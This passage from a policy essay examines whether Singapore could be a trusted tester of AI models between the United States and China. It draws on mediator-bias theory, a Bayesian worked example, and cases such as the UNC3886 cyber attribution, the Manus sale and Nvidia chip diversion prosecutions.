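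NIST's testers were not the reason Singapore chose it as a partner, since Washington announced CAISI's predecessor only after the first crosswalk was finished. The crosswalks also give CAISI no role in Singapore. But a Chinese official could still see NIST as more than a technical body, and regular contact with NIST would give IMDA's staff opportunities to share more than the crosswalks require.

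American companies have a more direct influence through the AI Verify Foundation. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* lists nine premier members, which guide AI Verify's strategy: Amazon Web Services, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce, IMDA and Resaro, a Singaporean testing company. Seven of the nine are American, up from five of seven in early 2024, and none is Chinese.

The AI Verify Foundation's general members include many Chinese companies. Its *What our general members say* includes statements from Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group. The foundation reports that Tencent, SenseTime International, RealAI and Concordia AI have also joined, as has Kimi, which shares its name with Moonshot AI's models. OpenAI and Meta are general members too, so these Chinese companies have the same rank as two of their main American competitors.

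The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, and Damo Academy, Alibaba's research arm, helped to create Project Moonshot, a testing toolkit from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation that has no connection with Moonshot AI. More recently, Singapore added a case study from Tencent to its guidance on governing AI agents, according to the Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*.

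Chinese companies thus belong to the Foundation, but are not among the members that set its direction. This could affect which risks its tools cover first. For example, if the premier members sell mostly closed models through the cloud, they may care less about fair tests for open-weight models, which Chinese developers specialise in.

But the influence has limits. AI Verify's software is open-source, so a Chinese laboratory can inspect the code, change it and publish its objections. The premier members' seats also give them no authority over the Singapore AISI, which would be more likely to test a Chinese frontier model.

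American companies also contribute to newer testing guidance. In October 2026 IMDA released a starter kit for testing AI agents, which recommends checking every step an agent takes, including what data it uses and whether it respects its permissions. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA consulted more than 20 organisations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Singaporean company Singtel. The Singapore AISI also contributed. It is sensible to consult companies that build and use agents, but if most of the prominent ones are American, the kit is likely to reflect the problems that American companies know best.

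### The Microsoft and Anthropic agreements

Singapore's agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic concern actual tests of models, so they are better evidence of dependence than the crosswalks. Both agreements are with companies, not the US government.

According to The Straits Times, IMDA and Microsoft agreed in the June 2026 memorandum to jointly develop ways of testing models, including how safely the models behave in different languages. Microsoft builds its own models and sells access to those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so it will help design tests for products it earns money from. It is also a premier member of the AI Verify Foundation.

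Microsoft has signed similar agreements with CAISI and with Britain's AI Security Institute. CAISI could therefore end up using a testing method that Microsoft develops with Singapore, and Singapore could end up using an American one. That need not harm China, since better methods help every tester. It would be more worrying if Microsoft's staff saw the results of Singapore's tests on unreleased Chinese models. Singapore could prevent this by letting Microsoft help with methods but excluding it from those tests.

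The October memorandum between Anthropic and Singapore's digital ministry covers training and AI adoption as well as evaluation. Singapore's government is already a large customer of Anthropic. More than 1,500 officers at its technology agency, GovTech, use Claude Code to build and maintain digital services, according to Koh. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a US$30 billion investment round in the company in February 2026.

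Singapore's government would therefore be evaluating a company whose software government engineers use every day, which adds to the conflict of interest from the investment. This would matter most to Beijing if it relied on Singapore's findings about Anthropic's models.

Singapore can't examine unreleased American models without dealing with American companies. It matters more whether Singapore can publish a bad result about a partner. It could show this by reserving the right to publish in each agreement and offering Chinese developers the same terms. Many Chinese companies already take part in the AI Verify Foundation, so Moonshot AI or Alibaba would be a natural choice for the first agreement with a Chinese developer.

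### An international standard for testing

Singapore has also taken its testing methods to a forum where China has a formal voice. In April 2026 it proposed a standard for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers red teaming and benchmarking (giving models a fixed set of questions or tasks and comparing their scores). The standard is meant to let different testers repeat each other's work and compare results, according to IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

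The proposal belongs to SC 42, the AI committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. Countries take part through their national standards bodies. SC 42 discussed it that month at a meeting in Singapore, which organisers expected to draw more than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies, including those of China and the United States.

China has no part in the crosswalk between Singapore's framework and NIST's, but Chinese experts in SC 42 can comment on a draft, propose changes and oppose the result.

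China takes SC 42 seriously. It has a national committee that mirrors SC 42, run from CESI, according to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). In November 2025 China hosted a meeting of SC 42's parent committee in Chengdu, which Americans also attended, and sent 29 experts led by a vice-president of CESI, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*.

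The United States cannot dictate SC 42's decisions either. In October 2024 SC 42 called a ballot on a proposed standard for describing machine-learning models and supported a Chinese expert, Wanzhong Ma, as its editor. The committee went ahead even though the United States and Britain objected and seven countries, including France and South Korea, abstained, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024).

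It is less clear how much Chinese experts are contributing to Singapore's proposal. IMDA and EnterpriseSG list China among the countries due at the April meeting, but do not name it as a drafter. By contrast, MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks and helped create Project Moonshot, says it is working on the text. So the best evidence of Chinese involvement is China's membership of the committee, which would let it influence the standard but does not show that it has tried.

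The proposal is largely Singaporean, since it builds on AI Verify and IMDA's guidance for testing applications. If Chinese experts accepted it after arguing over the details, Beijing would find it much harder to dismiss a test of R1 that used the method as an American exercise, because Singapore could point out that China had helped to approve it.

However, the standard will cover only part of what a tester between the two powers would need. ISO lists it as a technical specification, a type of document used when experts may not yet be ready to agree on a full international standard. A working group has prepared a draft. It covers systems that take written prompts and reply in text, so it may be of limited use for testing an agent that uses software tools to break into a network. Even with a standard method, governments would still have to decide which results were dangerous and who could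 see them.

Singapore's standards work also involves American partners. Alongside the April meeting, Singapore and the American National Standards Institute, which represents the United States at ISO, ran a training workshop for ASEAN countries. That is ordinary cooperation between standards bodies, but Singapore would look more even-handed if it ran a similar workshop with CESI.

### The accreditation scheme for testers

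The AI Verify Foundation's AI Tester Accreditation Programme could reduce Singapore's dependence on any one tester by approving several private firms. The first five are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). The Foundation assesses each firm's technical skill, finances and capacity, and accredits it for a year to run particular kinds of test.

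A Chinese testing company could apply, because the criteria published in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* require a commitment to doing business in Singapore but do not mention nationality. RealAI would be a plausible candidate, since it works on AI safety and already belongs to the Foundation. Neither RealAI nor any other well-known Chinese tester is among the first five.

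Resaro is in an awkward position because it is both a premier member of the Foundation and one of the firms the Foundation has accredited. It helps to guide the organisation that judges its competence. The accreditation may still be rigorous, but a sceptical government would want to know whether Resaro had any say in the criteria.

The scheme also has a modest purpose. AI Verify Foundation says that accreditation does not guarantee that a system is safe, and it does not cover changes made after the test. Much of the firms' recent work has been on ordinary applications. In a related Foundation programme, Knovel Engineering tested a voicebot that helps medical students practise talking to patients, and Resaro tested a legal research tool for the Singapore Academy of Law. Testing these applications is very different from testing whether an unreleased model can attack a power grid.

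An accredited tester could still be useful to Alibaba when it sells an AI product to a bank in Jakarta. If Singapore accredited RealAI, Alibaba could even hire a Chinese tester. That might satisfy both the bank and Beijing, which would have less to fear from a Chinese tester than from a foreign government. But American officials would have an obvious objection, because one Chinese company would be vouching for another's product with Singapore's approval.

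## Whether a tester has to be neutral to be believed

A tester does not have to be neutral to be believed, but a biased tester is more believable when its results go against its bias. American officials would discount a Chinese tester's praise for Alibaba's models, and Chinese officials would discount Singapore's praise for Anthropic's if they thought Singapore leaned towards the United States. But if a US-leaning Singapore reported that an American model was dangerous, Beijing would have unusually good reason to believe it.

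Political scientists have argued over a similar problem for decades, in work on mediators.

### Kydd's argument for biased mediators

Diplomats often assume that a mediator should be neutral. Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina after Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982. He thought an honest broker had to be neutral "above all". He correctly warned Argentina's generals that Britain would fight, but they did not believe him.

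In *Which Side Are You On?*, Kydd (2003) argues that Argentina's leaders had good reason to doubt Haig's warning that Britain would fight. Haig admitted that he sympathised with the British, so he would have wanted Argentina to withdraw whether or not Britain was bluffing. Kydd argues that a neutral mediator would also have had trouble being believed.

In his model, two countries bargain over how to divide something, such as territory. One is content with the present division but does not know whether the other is willing to fight for more. The contented country can offer a concession to try to avoid a war. Before it decides, it hears from a mediator who has imperfect information about the other country's willingness to fight. The mediator faces no penalty for lying. The mediator always prefers to avoid a war, and may also care about who gets what.

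Suppose the mediator learns that the other country is probably bluffing. If it reports this, the contented country will offer less, which raises the risk of war because the information might be wrong. A mediator that cares only about peace will therefore say the other country is ready to fight, whatever it has learned. The contented country can work this out, so it ignores the advice.

Kydd's illustrative numbers show why a mediator might be tempted not to tell the truth. The contented country starts with 60% of the prize. It will settle for 50% if it believes the other side is probably bluffing, and for about 42% if it believes the other side will probably fight. If the mediator learns that the other side is probably bluffing, telling the truth raises the chance of war from about 3% to 20%.

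A mediator who favors the contented country has a reason to tell it when a threat is a bluff, because that could spare it a concession. So when the mediator advises a concession, the country can believe it. But a mediator who cared about the division much more than the country did would report a bluff even after learning that the threat was probably real. Suppose 0 means no preference about the division and 1 means caring about it as much as the country does. With Kydd's numbers, the mediator's bias must then be between about 0.8 and 1.4 for its advice to be believed.

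Kydd's main example of success is from 1999, when the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade during NATO's bombing of Serbia. Russian officials warned Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd thinks Milosevic believed the warning because Russia was on his side. He acknowledges that another scholar doubts both that Russia was still on Serbia's side and that the threat of invasion mattered much.

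If the argument carries over to AI, a US-leaning Singapore is the wrong tester to reassure Beijing about an American model. Beijing would more readily believe a tester that shared its fears, such as CAICT, the Chinese industry ministry's research institute.

### The case for impartial mediators

Rauchhaus (2006), in *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management*, used a similar model and data on past disputes, and concluded that impartial mediators generally do better than biased ones. Rauchhaus and Kydd disagree partly because they define neutrality differently. Kydd's unbiased mediator does not care how the two sides divide the prize, while Rauchhaus's impartial mediator wants an outcome somewhere between the two settlements on offer. Rauchhaus's mediator therefore has a reason to speak up when either side is about to get too much, and isn't always tempted to give the advice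 most likely to keep the peace.

Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, writes that Savun (2008) thought relative bias matters most, meaning how close a mediator is to one side compared with the other. On that view, Beijing should weigh Singapore's F-35s and the American ships at Changi against Singapore's trade with China, its investments there and its regular meetings with Chinese leaders. Singapore would look less biased by that measure than a country with similar American ties and few Chinese ones.

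Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to step in. If so, the mediations that took place are a skewed sample, and studies of them may give a wrong idea of what a better mediator could have done. Menninga found that, in civil wars between 1989 and 2005, an agreement was more likely when the mediators included a friend of each side, but only if the team was small.

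The most relevant study for a US-China agreement on AI is a later paper by Kydd, *The Honest Broker* (2005), which looks at disputes in which each side fears that the other will cheat. The mediator's job is to tell each side whether it can trust the other. Kydd concludes that unbiased mediators do this best, but that wanting peace is still not enough, because a mediator that only wants the two sides to cooperate will vouch for both of them even if one is planning to cheat. To be believed in a single encounter, the mediator must prefer no deal to a deal that either side exploits. A mediator that expects to deal with the same parties again also has a reputation to protect, which can make up for a limited amount of bias.

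Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that Singapore wants to stay friends with both the US and China, and it would suffer badly if they fell out. Singapore would therefore be tempted to report that everyone was keeping their promises, a temptation that has little to do with its defence ties. Beijing might reasonably worry more that Singapore would avoid accusing anyone than that it would take America's side.

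Singapore does have reasons to resist the temptation. It depends on computer networks and could be harmed by a dangerous American or Chinese model, so it would not want an agreement that let either side cheat. It also expects to deal with both governments for decades, and either one might eventually discover that Singapore had covered something up.

### How a tester differs from a mediator

Testers have a large advantage over most mediators because they can find things out for themselves. *When is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) shows why this matters. It studies mediators who carry messages between two sides and know only what each side tells them. A country that would bluff to its opponent will also bluff to such a mediator. The paper proves that, in a wide range of bargaining situations, the mediator can then achieve no more than the two sides could by talking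 directly, whatever the mediator's bias.

Their data on disputes between 1937 and 1985 fit this conclusion. They contrast such mediators with Robert Gates, an American envoy who visited India and Pakistan during their 1990 crisis. Gates could show both governments American intelligence and war-game results that neither had.

A tester who runs an American model and watches what it does is in a position like Gates's. But if Anthropic supplied only its own test results, or a weakened version of the model, Singapore would be doing little more than passing on Anthropic's claims. A neutral tester would have the same problem, because even an honest tester can pass on a developer's lie.

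Outsiders can also repeat some of a tester's work. Chinese researchers could rerun a test of R1, for example, whereas Milosevic could only find out whether NATO would invade by risking an invasion. Singapore's motives therefore matter most when it tests unreleased American models, which Chinese researchers cannot test themselves.

A tester can also be biased without lying. Kydd's mediator decides whether to report honestly what it has learned. Singapore's testers might believe their report on an American model and still have chosen tests that its developer suggested, or given the model the benefit of the doubt on a borderline result. Chinese officials would then have a source biased in a predictable direction. Calvert's *The Value of Biased Information* (1985) studies how a rational decision-maker should use such advice.

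### A worked example from China's side

Suppose Chinese officials think an unreleased American model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, where "safe" means that its safeguards reliably stop it from attacking foreign networks. Singapore tests the model and announces whether it passed.

This comparison of two kinds of tester uses invented error rates. A neutral tester fails 10% of safe models and passes 10% of unsafe ones. A US-leaning tester gives American models the benefit of the doubt, so it fails only 2% of the safe ones but passes 50% of the unsafe ones.

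If each tester examined 100 such models, 50 of them safe and 50 unsafe, these would be the average results:

| | Neutral tester | US-leaning tester |
|---|---|---|
| Safe models that pass | 45 | 49 |
| Unsafe models that pass | 5 | 25 |
| Safe models that fail | 5 | 1 |
| Unsafe models that fail | 45 | 25 |
| Chance that a model is safe after a pass | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% | 49 ÷ 74 = about 66% |
| Chance that a model is safe after a fail | 5 ÷ 50 = 10% | 1 ÷ 26 = about 4% |

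The last two rows use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. The chance that a model is safe after a pass is the number of safe models that pass divided by the total number of models that pass.

A US-leaning tester's bias makes its passes weaker evidence and its fails stronger evidence. A pass from a neutral tester raises Chinese officials' confidence that the model is safe from 50% to 90%, but a pass from the US-leaning tester raises it only to 66%. The US-leaning tester hardly ever fails a safe American model, so when it does fail one, the officials can be about 96% sure that the model is unsafe.

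That difference could change what Beijing does. Suppose China would take a disruptive precaution, such as disconnecting some government systems from the internet, only if it was at least 95% sure that the model was unsafe. It would then act on a fail from the US-leaning tester but not on one from the neutral tester, which leaves a 10% chance that the model is safe. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers 1998) makes the same point about foreign policy advisers. Following Calvert, it argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

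China would still usually be better off with the neutral tester. The US-leaning tester misjudges 26 of the 100 models, compared with 10 for the neutral one, and it passes half of the unsafe ones. Its failing results are convincing partly because it gives so few of them.

This is a problem for Singapore if it has to check an agreement between the United States and China, the hardest job it could be given. If both countries kept their promises, most of the results would be passes, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the passes for American models. Suspicion that Singapore favors the United States would weaken those results the most.

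The effect reverses for Chinese models. Suppose the US-leaning tester failed half of the safe Chinese models and passed only 2% of the unsafe ones. A Chinese model that passed would then have about a 96% chance of being safe (25 ÷ 26), which should impress a bank in Jakarta or an official in Washington. But a safe model would have only a 50% chance of passing, compared with 90% under the neutral tester. Alibaba would have to decide whether a more valuable pass was worth the lower chance of getting one.

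All of this depends on China knowing roughly how biased the tester is. If Chinese officials believed that Singapore would pass every American model, they would learn nothing from a pass and would still think the model as likely to be safe as not. They might also suspect Singapore of failing an unimportant American model to look independent. Several harsh reports would therefore help Singapore's reputation more than one would, especially if some were about models that Anthropic or Microsoft badly wanted to sell.

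Beijing may also have to choose between a tester it trusts and one that knows more. CAICT shares Beijing's interests but cannot examine unreleased American models. If Singapore ever can, it will probably be because of the American ties that make China doubt it. Kydd thinks good mediators are rare for this reason, and points out that Haig understood the British well partly because he had worked with them for so long. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader facing a similar choice and find that the leader drops the better-informed adviser if that adviser's bias grows too large. China could consult both testers, but CAICT could not check Singapore's work on a model it had never seen.

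### Why a neutral tester might still not get access

The example is about whether China would rely on Singapore's findings. If China submitted one of its own unreleased models, its officials could compare Singapore's findings with CAICT's, and they would mainly fear a leak to Washington.

A tester's accuracy does not reduce that risk. Suppose a leak would harm China 20 times as much as a good report would help it. Submitting to testing would then do China more harm than good on average if the chance of a leak was above 5%, even if Singapore's tests were perfectly accurate and fair.

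Fey and Ramsay describe a related problem. You have a reason to hide the truth from a mediator who can convince your opponent of what it has learned about you. You can safely tell everything to a mediator nobody believes, but then it is useless as a go-between. The more Washington trusts Singapore's word, the more useful a leak about a Chinese model would be to American officials, and the more reluctant Beijing should be to hand the model over. A Chinese developer might also submit a weakened version, much as a country might bluff to a mediator.

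Better evidence of Singapore's neutrality would therefore do more to persuade China to rely on its tests than to submit models for them.

### How Singapore named a hacking group but not a country

Singapore has not had to announce that an American or Chinese AI model is dangerous. The closest precedent is from cybersecurity. On 18 July 2025 K Shanmugam, its coordinating minister for national security, announced that a group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. It was the first time Singapore had publicly blamed a sophisticated hacking group by name, according to *What Singapore's First Public Cyber Attribution Tells Us*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. Shanmugam did not mention China, but Mandiant, the Google-owned security company that gave UNC3886 its label, describes the group as linked to China.

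When reporters pressed him the next day, he said the government was confident about which group was responsible, but that whom the group was linked to was "not something I want to go into", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Doorstop on Cybersecurity Incident* (2025). He also used the word "speculative" when answering a question about whether Singapore feared retaliation, but a commentary from RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, took him to mean that the link to China was speculative. Under either reading, he did not accuse Beijing.

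The Chinese embassy responded anyway, but it did not criticise the Singapore government. It rejected the link to China as "groundless smears and accusations", according to Reuters' *China denies link to espionage group accused of attacking Singapore critical infrastructure*, and RUSI notes that it addressed the statement to Singapore's newspapers. In August the embassy wrote a letter to the editor, published in The Straits Times as *China firmly against and cracks down on all forms of cyber attacks* (2025), complaining about a newspaper commentary that had relied mainly on Mandiant and American officials.

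The same thing happened in February 2026, after Singapore disclosed that the attackers had stolen a small amount of technical data. The embassy expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with reports by "certain media outlets", according to Stomp's *Chinese Embassy in S'pore expresses 'strong dissatisfaction'*.

China was less careful with the United States. In August 2026, after American law enforcement disrupted internet domains that it said Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using, China directly warned the United States against "smearing" it, according to CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026).

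China does not seem to have punished Singapore much for its announcement. It hosted the second round of the two countries' digital dialogue in Chongqing that September, about two months after Shanmugam's speech. Beijing may have complained in private, but it evidently did not think the matter worth a public quarrel. This is fairly good evidence that China would tolerate a critical report on a public model like R1, as long as Singapore described what the model did without accusing the Chinese government of anything.

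In its letter, the embassy objected to the American sources, so Chinese officials who wanted to attack such a report would probably look for Microsoft's or Google's part in designing the tests.

However, Singapore had a stronger reason to speak about UNC3886 than it would have about most AI models, because the group was attacking Singapore's infrastructure. Shanmugam said Singaporeans ought to know where the attack was coming from. A flaw in an American model that mainly threatened Chinese networks would give Singapore much less reason to risk offending a friendly government.

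Singapore has also declined to say who was behind serious attacks on itself. In 2018 hackers stole the medical data of about 1.5 million patients, including Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister. The government chose not to name the hackers, arguing that doing so would not make the country more secure, according to Techgoondu's *Facing attack on critical infrastructure, Singapore calls out hackers this time* (2025). In the July 2025 speech, Shanmugam said a 2014 attacker on Singapore's foreign ministry was "likely linked to a foreign Government" but did not say which one. He added that the government does not make all attacks public, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *CSA 10th Anniversary Dinner* (2025).

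Singapore has been similarly indirect with the Americans. After the US embassy posted a video mocking China's position on the South China Sea, Singapore's foreign ministry rejected attempts by "foreign embassies" to stir up Singaporeans over other countries' disputes, according to StratNews Global's *US, China Clash Online; Singapore Urges Restraint*. The ministry did not single out the American embassy in that passage.

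### Huawei and Singapore's 5G networks

Singapore's choice of 5G equipment followed the same pattern. By 2020 the United States was urging other countries to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their networks because of the risk of spying. Singapore announced no ban, and the government said it had not excluded any supplier. IMDA, the agency behind AI Verify, awarded two nationwide licences and let the operators choose suppliers that met its security requirements. Singtel chose Ericsson of Sweden, and a joint venture between StarHub and M1 chose Nokia of Finland. Huawei won a smaller role, supplying a local network for another operator, TPG.

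This spared Beijing a public insult and gave Washington much of what it wanted. But outsiders could not tell whether Huawei lost the main contracts because of security, price, performance or politics. Singapore never had to publish a judgment on whether Huawei's equipment was safe.

Singapore named UNC3886 and let others name China. It could do something similar as a tester by reporting that R1 helped with a certain kind of cyberattack and letting others decide whether to use the model. This would be harder if Singapore were checking an agreement, because it would have to say whether a model had crossed the agreed limit. Both governments would know whose model it was, so a fail would be an accusation however politely Singapore worded it.

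### Whether this restraint would help

Beijing could take some comfort from this record, because Singapore seems unlikely to use a bad test result to embarrass China or to join an American campaign against a Chinese company. RUSI notes that Western countries may be eager for Singapore to join them in publicly blaming states for cyberattacks, but that Singapore prefers to manage the risks on its own terms.

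The same habit would make Singapore less useful to Beijing as a tester of American models. Suppose Singapore was the neutral tester in the example, but published only its passes and told developers privately about the fails. It tested 100 American models, of which 50 failed, and left another 100 untested. Five of the failed models and 50 of the untested ones were safe, but China could not tell the two groups apart. Chinese officials who saw no result for a model would then put the chance that it was safe at 55 ÷ 150, or about 37%. If the model had failed, Singapore would know that the chance was only 10%.

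Withholding bad results would do even more damage if Singapore leaned towards the United States. Beijing would then have most reason to believe Singapore when it gave American models failing grades, but Singapore would also be most tempted to withhold those grades. Chinese officials who welcomed Singapore's discretion about R1 should therefore want it to commit to publishing bad results about American models, even though it would have to apply the same rule to Chinese ones.

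Washington would have the opposite worry, that Singapore might find a serious danger in a Chinese model and play it down. But although Singapore stays silent about China in public, it could still name China to American officials in private, since Singapore and the United States have agreed to share information about cyber threats. Such private reports would reassure Washington, but Beijing would fear them if it submitted an unreleased model.

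## Chinese firms in Singapore and whether Washington would trust the tests

Washington would probably accept Singapore's tests of public Chinese models, because CAISI can download the models and repeat the tests. Washington has more reason to hesitate over unreleased models. Many Chinese companies operate in Singapore, a state-funded programme there reportedly builds on an Alibaba model, and US officials suspect that companies in Singapore have helped send restricted American chips to China.

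These worries would matter most if Singapore had to check compliance with a US-China agreement, because Washington would then have to submit American models and rely on the results for Chinese ones. US officials who thought Singapore was careless with secrets would not want to submit American models, and those who thought it was lenient with Chinese companies would not believe a passing result for an Alibaba model.

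Singapore could ease some of these worries, but often only by alarming Beijing. For example, if it barred Chinese-owned companies from helping its testers, American developers would worry less about theft, but Chinese officials would have new evidence that Singapore had taken a side.

### Why Chinese AI companies come to Singapore

Large Chinese companies usually open a branch in Singapore and keep their headquarters in China. Start-ups are more likely to move altogether. They want to reassure foreign customers that Beijing cannot access their intellectual property, according to Milli Chronicle's *Singapore emerges as neutral AI hub amid intensifying US-China tech rivalry*. Kerry Goh, chief executive of the investment firm Kamet Capital, said that moving gives international clients "comfort" because Singapore then governs the company's data and intellectual property. Goh gave the example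 of an AI video venture launched by former Alibaba executives. Singapore also offers fast visas for skilled workers and tax benefits for companies that register intellectual property there.

Moving to Singapore can also help a Chinese start-up get American money and technology. The United States limits American investment in Chinese AI companies, and its chip controls depend partly on where a company or its parent has its headquarters. A start-up that becomes Singaporean may escape both.

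To be believed, though, the start-up would probably have to close its Chinese offices, move its parent company out of China and find investors elsewhere. A Singapore address means little if the engineers, the data and the controlling shareholders are still in Beijing, where the authorities can put pressure on them.

Even that might not satisfy Washington. TikTok had a Singaporean chief executive and headquarters in Singapore and Los Angeles, but in 2024 Congress passed a law requiring its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or face a US ban.

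In Beijing on 21 November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Chinese companies were "a tremendous plus for Singapore" because they brought in technology and employed Singaporeans. But he also called it a "real concern" that some firms abused the country's trusted position to get around US export controls (Yew, 2026, *S’pore welcomes genuine Chinese investments, but not abuse of its trusted position*). Critics call it "Singapore-washing" when a company uses Singapore to hide its Chinese links.

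An American official might wonder whether a government that values Chinese companies so highly would publish a damaging report on one of them. But American companies also employ many Singaporeans, so Singapore has commercial reasons to be lenient with both sides.

Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned that China and the United States might both come to see Singapore as a grey zone for transferring technology. Manus, a start-up that moved there in 2025, has since had trouble with Beijing for that reason.

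### How Beijing undid the sale of Manus

Butterfly Effect started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In March 2025 it launched Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports. The American investment firm Benchmark then led a US$75 million funding round. After that, the company closed its China offices, laid off staff and re-incorporated its parent in Singapore, which let it avoid the US limits on investing in Chinese AI firms, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

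In late December 2025 Meta bought Manus for more than US$2 billion. Manus's move to Singapore had apparently satisfied its American buyer, but Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon after Meta announced the deal and blocked it in April 2026 on national security grounds. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

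Meta had already taken over Manus, so it had to undo the purchase. In early June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from Meta's internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August, Manus told some users that it would delete data they had generated since 29 December, the day Meta acquired it (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal*, 2026).

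By September the founders were back in control. There was talk that Tencent might become the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). A company that left China partly to please American investors would then have a Chinese technology giant as its largest shareholder.

Beijing evidently still considers an AI company Chinese after it moves its headquarters abroad. China Money Network describes the order as part of an effort to stop American firms from acquiring Chinese AI talent and intellectual property. On that view, Beijing lays claim to the people and the technology wherever the company is registered.

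This matters for testing because Singapore might hope to examine unreleased models from companies like Manus without asking China. Formally, a Singaporean company would be showing its product to a Singaporean institute. But after Beijing blocked Manus's sale to Meta, the founders would be unwise to do this without finding out what Beijing thought. Beijing did not block the company's earlier move to Singapore, so it may care less about what Singapore learns than about what Americans could get through Singapore.

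American officials could instead conclude that if Beijing can force a Singaporean company to reverse a US$2 billion sale, it might also be able to make one hand over secrets. That would be a good reason to keep Chinese-founded companies away from tests of unreleased American models, even if the AI Verify Foundation had accredited them as testers. It would be a weaker reason to distrust the Singapore AISI, because Beijing's power over Manus presumably came from the company's Chinese roots, which a Singaporean public institute doesn't have.

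### A Singaporean language model built on Qwen

Singapore's government is also connected to Chinese AI through its own research. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of language models for South-east Asia. It built earlier versions on models from Meta and Google, but in November 2025 it reportedly chose Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models as the base for a new version.

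The reported reasons were technical. Alibaba had trained Qwen on 119 languages and dialects, while Western models were often weak in languages such as Thai and Malay. The new version was also small enough to run on a good laptop, which suits companies that cannot afford much computing power.

Washington's view of Alibaba has since hardened. In June 2026 the Pentagon put the company on its list of "Chinese military enterprises", according to NTU Singapore's *The US expands its list of "Chinese military enterprises"* (2026). Three months later, US agencies accused Alibaba and others of copying American models.

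Singapore's use of Qwen now gives it a small stake in the model's reputation, which is a better American objection than one about data access. If the Singapore AISI found a serious flaw in Qwen, the finding would embarrass another publicly funded programme and might worry the companies that use SEA-LION. Using Qwen does not give Alibaba access to Singapore's data, because AI Singapore can run the model on its own computers.

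Beijing can make a similar complaint about the Anthropic investment by Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, which involves far more money. Having both interests makes it harder to argue that Singapore is simply in one camp. But they do not offset each other when Singapore tests a particular model, because the stake in Anthropic would not make a lenient report on Qwen any more accurate.

### The prosecution over Nvidia servers

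American suspicion of Singapore is strongest over chips. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips, most of which come from the American company Nvidia. A Chinese company can get around the restrictions by buying the chips through a middleman or by renting chips in another country over the internet.

Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's global revenue from chip sales in 2025, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Much of the gap may be innocent, because companies can pay through a Singapore office and have the chips delivered elsewhere. The prime minister says the vast majority of the chips never enter Singapore. That also means the government cannot easily check where they end up. He told reporters in Beijing that it has "no control, no visibility" over how buyers use them in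 other countries.

In January 2025, after DeepSeek showed how capable Chinese models had become, US lawmakers called for strict licensing for countries that would not crack down on shipments to China, and singled out Singapore. In February, Singapore's police and customs began investigating several companies after an anonymous tip, and by the end of the month prosecutors had charged three men with fraud.

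The case concerns servers from the American suppliers Dell and Super Micro that may have contained Nvidia chips. Companies in Singapore received the servers and exported them to Malaysia, according to Chua's *Nvidia chips case* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the accused committed fraud by making false representations when buying the servers. The police have also been investigating whether some servers went on from Malaysia to another country, contrary to what companies had declared in Singapore.

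By July 2026 prosecutors had charged four people and four companies, and the authorities had seized S$56 million in assets. On 13 November prosecutors charged a fifth person, a director of one of two companies that had allegedly acquired 917 servers from one of the accused firms. That brought the total charged to five people and six companies, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The courts do not appear to have reached a verdict on any of them.

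The prosecution is fairly good evidence that Singapore will act against companies that misuse its position. It is weaker evidence that Singapore would act quickly, since the first defendants have waited more than 20 months for an outcome, or that it would prevent misuse, since the investigation began only after an anonymous tip. If a tester leaked a developer's model, discovering the leak that late would be of little comfort to the developer.

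### Megaspeed and the fear of espionage

In a larger case, Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud computing company, allegedly channelled more than US$7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through subsidiaries in the region, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). The company denies wrongdoing.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that was spun off from a Chinese gaming firm, shows why Washington might distrust tests of Chinese AI in Singapore. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that US officials were investigating whether the company had helped China evade export controls on Nvidia chips. Singapore police said they were also investigating Megaspeed. The company said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

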